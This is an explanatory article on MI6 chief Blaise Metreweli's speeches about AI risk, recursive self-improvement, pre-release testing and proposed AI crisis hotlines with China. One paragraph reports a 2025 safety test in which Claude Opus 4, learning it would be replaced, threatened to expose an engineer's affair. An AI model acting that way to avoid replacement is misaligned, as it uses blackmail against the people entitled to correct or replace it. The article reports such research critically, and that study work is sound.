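The London speech was about human agency, people's ability to make their own choices. Metreweli said that Britain was operating "in a space between peace and war", and that new technologies would increase the speed and scale of every threat. She said that AI, biotechnology and quantum computing were starting to combine, and that discoveries that cure disease could also create weapons. Online, she said, algorithms were appealing to people's biases while falsehood spread faster than fact. She argued that none of this made conflict inevitable, because people still have to judge information and "only people can decide which path to follow".

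She applied the idea to agents who choose to help MI6, to officers who take the time to listen to them, and to members of the public, whom she asked to check their sources. The idea is so broad that a listener could agree with all of it and still not know whether she wanted governments to regulate AI. She also called human choice the "one constant" in an age of uncertainty, but a year later she was talking about how to keep it.

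Metreweli said MI6 would use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills". She did not spell out how the work would be divided, but the job suggests that software could translate, summarise and search large amounts of data for people worth approaching, while officers would still have to win agents' trust. Moore had already described some of these uses for software. Metreweli also said that every algorithmic decision had implications for the safety of officers and agents.

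Metreweli said officers would become "as fluent in Python as we are in multiple other languages". Python is a programming language popular for data analysis and AI. Taken literally, this would require an enormous training programme. She probably meant something looser, since she also said that mastery of technology should show in "the mindset of every officer". A case officer who can read a little code can better judge what a tool can do and when it might expose someone.

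International Intrigue's *A spy chief's dark outlook* counted 18 references to technology in Metreweli's speech but found her remarks about power more striking. She said control over advanced technologies was moving from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals, and that some algorithms were becoming as powerful as states. This is awkward for an intelligence service whose main job is to tell ministers what other governments intend. If a company decides what an AI system can do and who may use it, knowing a government's plans is not enough. She did not say what governments should do about the shift.

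Metreweli devoted one sentence to China, saying MI6 must keep informing the government about the country's rise and what it meant for British security, and chose to concentrate on Russia. She said nothing about AI systems escaping human control, although Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had raised the subject two months earlier. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that he said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, and that British spies had begun work on the risk from rogue systems. Metreweli very likely knew about that work, so she probably left it out because it did not suit a speech about human choice.

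### "SOE instincts"

In her London speech, Metreweli said MI6 would sharpen its edge with audacity, "tapping into – if you like – our historical SOE instincts". Britain set up the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in July 1940 to carry out sabotage and support resistance in enemy-held territory. The line excited some commentators, and some took her to mean that MI6 would start to fight Russia's intelligence services with their own methods.

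Dan Lomas rejected that reading in a guest commentary for RUSI, *Is the UK About to See SOE Reborn?* He pointed out that MI6 and SOE had been rivals. MI6 wanted to build networks of agents quietly, and it complained that SOE's operations interrupted or endangered them. Blowing up a railway line, for example, brings the police to the area where the agents live. MI6 took over special operations after the war, but they were a small part of its work even in the 1950s, when some of its officers were keenest on them. Lomas argued that MI6 now has its effect mainly by giving other departments intelligence they can act on. It also contributes to the National Cyber Force, alongside GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence.

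An earlier Chief, Alex Younger, also talked this way. Lomas notes that in 2018 he said MI6 needed to "master covert action in the digital age".

Her own text mostly supports Lomas. Soon after mentioning SOE, she said MI6 would never stoop to its opponents' tactics. But she also said "intelligence must drive action". She may have been thinking less of sabotage than of the officers' complaint that MI6's reports left ministers unsure what to do.

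### Visits and partnerships in 2026

Little is publicly known about what Metreweli did between the two speeches, and most of it is travel. In March 2026, at a time of high tension in the eastern Mediterranean, she visited Nicosia and met Nikos Christodoulides, the president of Cyprus (Kalatzis, 2026, *Meeting between Christodoulides and the head of the British intelligence services*). She also visited Kyiv a few weeks before the Doha speech and found the water and electricity cut off. When Younger died in 2026, MI6 published her tribute praising his "lasting and distinctive contribution" to Britain and to global security.

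Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reported in September that Metreweli had been visiting countries that might become intelligence partners, because she wanted Britain to depend less on American data. This is plausible, since the press had named relations with Washington as one of her main challenges when she was appointed, but she has not confirmed it in public. In Doha she said only that she had seen "relationships deepen, alliances expand" over the year, and she spoke of working with American partners on AI.

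### The AI risks MI6 is tracking

In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) described conflict, technology and the loss of trust as connected forces. She said Russia had suffered over 1.6 million casualties in Ukraine and had taken just 0.3% of the country that year. She warned that Russia would use AI to manipulate people individually and on a large scale. As an example of Russian disinformation, she cited a "completely fake" story from that week about a call between Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French President.

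MI6 and its partners were also tracking what she called "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks". AI might make it easier to obtain or develop chemical or biological weapons, or autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Metreweli's first job at MI6 was in counter-proliferation. An AI system that supplied expertise would remove one obstacle to making a weapon, though the maker would still need materials and somewhere to work.

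She also listed attacks on critical national infrastructure and on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and government messages secure. *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, linked this to warnings that same week from AI companies and the US National Security Agency that AI could undermine existing digital defences. "Tracking" a risk means watching for it, and Metreweli did not claim that anyone had yet used AI to build such a weapon.

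In her warning about cyber security, Metreweli said that defenders had "in recent weeks" been racing to patch flaws that AI had discovered before attackers could exploit them. This is hard because defenders have to write a fix, test it and get every affected organisation to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that has not. Attackers can also study a published fix to work out what the flaw was, and AI makes that quicker.

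"We should expect a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead," Metreweli said. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reported that she urged states, businesses and individuals to "act now" and follow their national cyber security guidance. Burnham had said that week that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, was "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later.

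### Recursive self-improvement

Metreweli warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. She called it "imminent" and said there must be mechanisms to ensure that AI's abilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them".

The worry is that if each generation of AI shortens the time needed to produce the next, people will have less time to check each system, and the systems will also be harder to understand. People may then have to rely on AI to do the checking, which helps only if they can trust it.

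Metreweli's use of "imminent" turns a long-standing theoretical concern into a forecast, though she gave no date. According to the Associated Press, she said that MI6 was "with the labs" and that this gave it an "unusual and privileged view" of AI. Her forecast may rest on what developers have told MI6 privately, but outsiders cannot check that.

Some people at the AI companies share her concern. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, compares her remarks with those of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger also fears that AI will improve its successors faster than people can learn to control them. His personal estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years is more than one in ten.

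Lin also describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. The test shows that a model can work against the people in charge of it, which is why the pace of improvement matters. It does not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort.

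### What she asked developers to do

Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. "It is a one-way door." This is especially true of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) are published for anyone to download. A company can correct or withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but people who have downloaded the weights can go on using the old version after the company has fixed a dangerous fault.

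Independent testing needs people and money. Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* that, according to Metreweli, the UK government's AI Security Institute receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or £4 in every £100,000. There has been some progress without new laws. In October 2026, according to Lin, Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, see about as much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, although it can make METR withhold certain kinds of information. But a test is of limited use unless someone can delay the release of a model that fails it. Metreweli put her request to the developers, who already have that power but also have the strongest commercial reasons not to use it.

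She also wanted developers to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities. This could mean letting maintainers of important software use the model before anyone else, so they can find and fix flaws. The head start helps less if a rival releases an equally capable model a few weeks later.

Her other request was to keep a human at the point of decision as AI systems become more autonomous. This is hard to do well, because a person who has to approve hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is only nominally in charge. Metreweli seemed aware of the problem, as she said people could feel overwhelmed by having to respond to "autonomous systems that never sleep", but she did not offer a solution.

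None of this is a call for slower AI development. *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown* reported that Moore, her predecessor, made one in 2026. He wanted "to find a way of slowing things down" while governments and businesses dealt with models that can act like extremely capable hackers. Moore had retired and was free to say so, but a serving Chief who said the same would have been setting out a policy that the government had not adopted.

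### Hotlines with China

The clearest change from the London speech was on China. "We need not agree on everything," Metreweli said in Doha, but the two countries could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation", and on keeping humans in control. She said Chinese labs were "at the cutting edge of open-weight development" and the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in managing the technology. She still described China as a challenge to British security, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026).

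She reasoned that no country can make AI safe alone because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." Earlier in the speech, she said that hostile acts short of war have no established rules, which makes it hard to know how to respond and easy to misjudge the other side. This is another reason for hotlines. If an AI system disrupted a power grid, for example, officials might not know whether a government or a criminal was responsible, or whether the system had malfunctioned. With a hotline, they could ask before retaliating.

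They would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Incident reports also carry a risk, because a government that admits a failure may reveal a weakness. These are reasons to expect slow negotiations, and there was no sign in Doha that any had begun. Europeans TODAY noted that Metreweli announced neither an agreement nor a timetable. She recalled the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and China both backed a declaration calling for international cooperation, but that declaration did not set up a hotline.

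### Voluntary rules and government policy

Metreweli argued that developers should not wait for laws, because regulation would "lag the exponential development of this technology". A law can take years to pass and may be out of date by the time it takes effect. She attributed the view that regulation would lag to two other people, apparently Burnham and King Charles III. The King had gathered industry executives that week to unveil principles for the "responsible development" of AI. Metreweli said that containing the threats meant acting before anyone was forced to, by developing "an adaptive moral framework". By "adaptive" she presumably meant that developers can change their own principles as quickly as the technology changes.

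The idea's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. A careful company may lose customers to one that ignores the principles, and companies would judge their own conduct. The idea is also in tension with her London speech, in which she presented the shift of power from states to companies as a danger. Voluntary principles could still be useful while legislators catch up, and her requests for outside testing and a global agreement suggest she did not think they would be enough.

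The global agreement is government policy. Burnham had promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of leading industrial and developing economies, in 2027. Metreweli told the forum that Britain would use the presidency to reach an agreement on what she called "AI for Good". Her emphasis on keeping humans in charge also matched Burnham's warning that week that AI was in danger of moving beyond human control. She also repeated the government's advice to the public to stock up on goods in case of disruption.

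The detailed requests to developers and the proposed hotlines with China are more closely associated with her, but even these are probably not purely her own views. The Foreign Office and MI6 published the speech jointly, and a Chief would be unlikely to propose new contacts with Beijing against the Foreign Secretary's wishes.

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, responded the same day at a defence conference in California, and he was more optimistic. He used Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the technology could help to cure diseases and improve food and water security. "It's like any technology," he said, and people needed to make sure that it was "properly directed for the right things". Metreweli had also spoken of AI's "incredible life-enhancing potential", but they differed over the danger. Ratcliffe treated AI as a tool that people might point in the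 wrong direction, while Metreweli also feared that they might lose the ability to direct it. He expressed no support for her proposals for hotlines and testing before release, though a few remarks at a conference do not amount to an American policy on them.

### Changes inside MI6

In both speeches, Metreweli talked about how MI6 uses technology, but gave little detail. In London, she promised that technology would "infuse everything we do", including work in the field, and that the service would recruit data scientists and engineers alongside linguists and case officers. She set no targets or dates. MI6 has not published how many officers have learnt to program or whether it has changed its training.

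In Doha she called MI6 an early adopter of AI, both to spot threats and to understand the technology. The claim is credible, but most of the evidence dates from before she was Chief. In the 2023 speech where he described MI6's use of AI, Moore also predicted that Western spies would increasingly have to track hostile states' malign use of it, according to the South China Morning Post. Metreweli's description of MI6's work in 2026 closely matches that prediction.

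McCallum opened a centre on AI threats at MI5 in October 2026, as Constantin reported. MI6 has announced nothing similar, though it may have made changes that it prefers to keep secret. The public evidence of change inside MI6 under Metreweli is more modest. In her first weeks as Chief, a colleague told McElvoy that Moore's Turkish furnishings had gone from the office, and another said it felt very bare.
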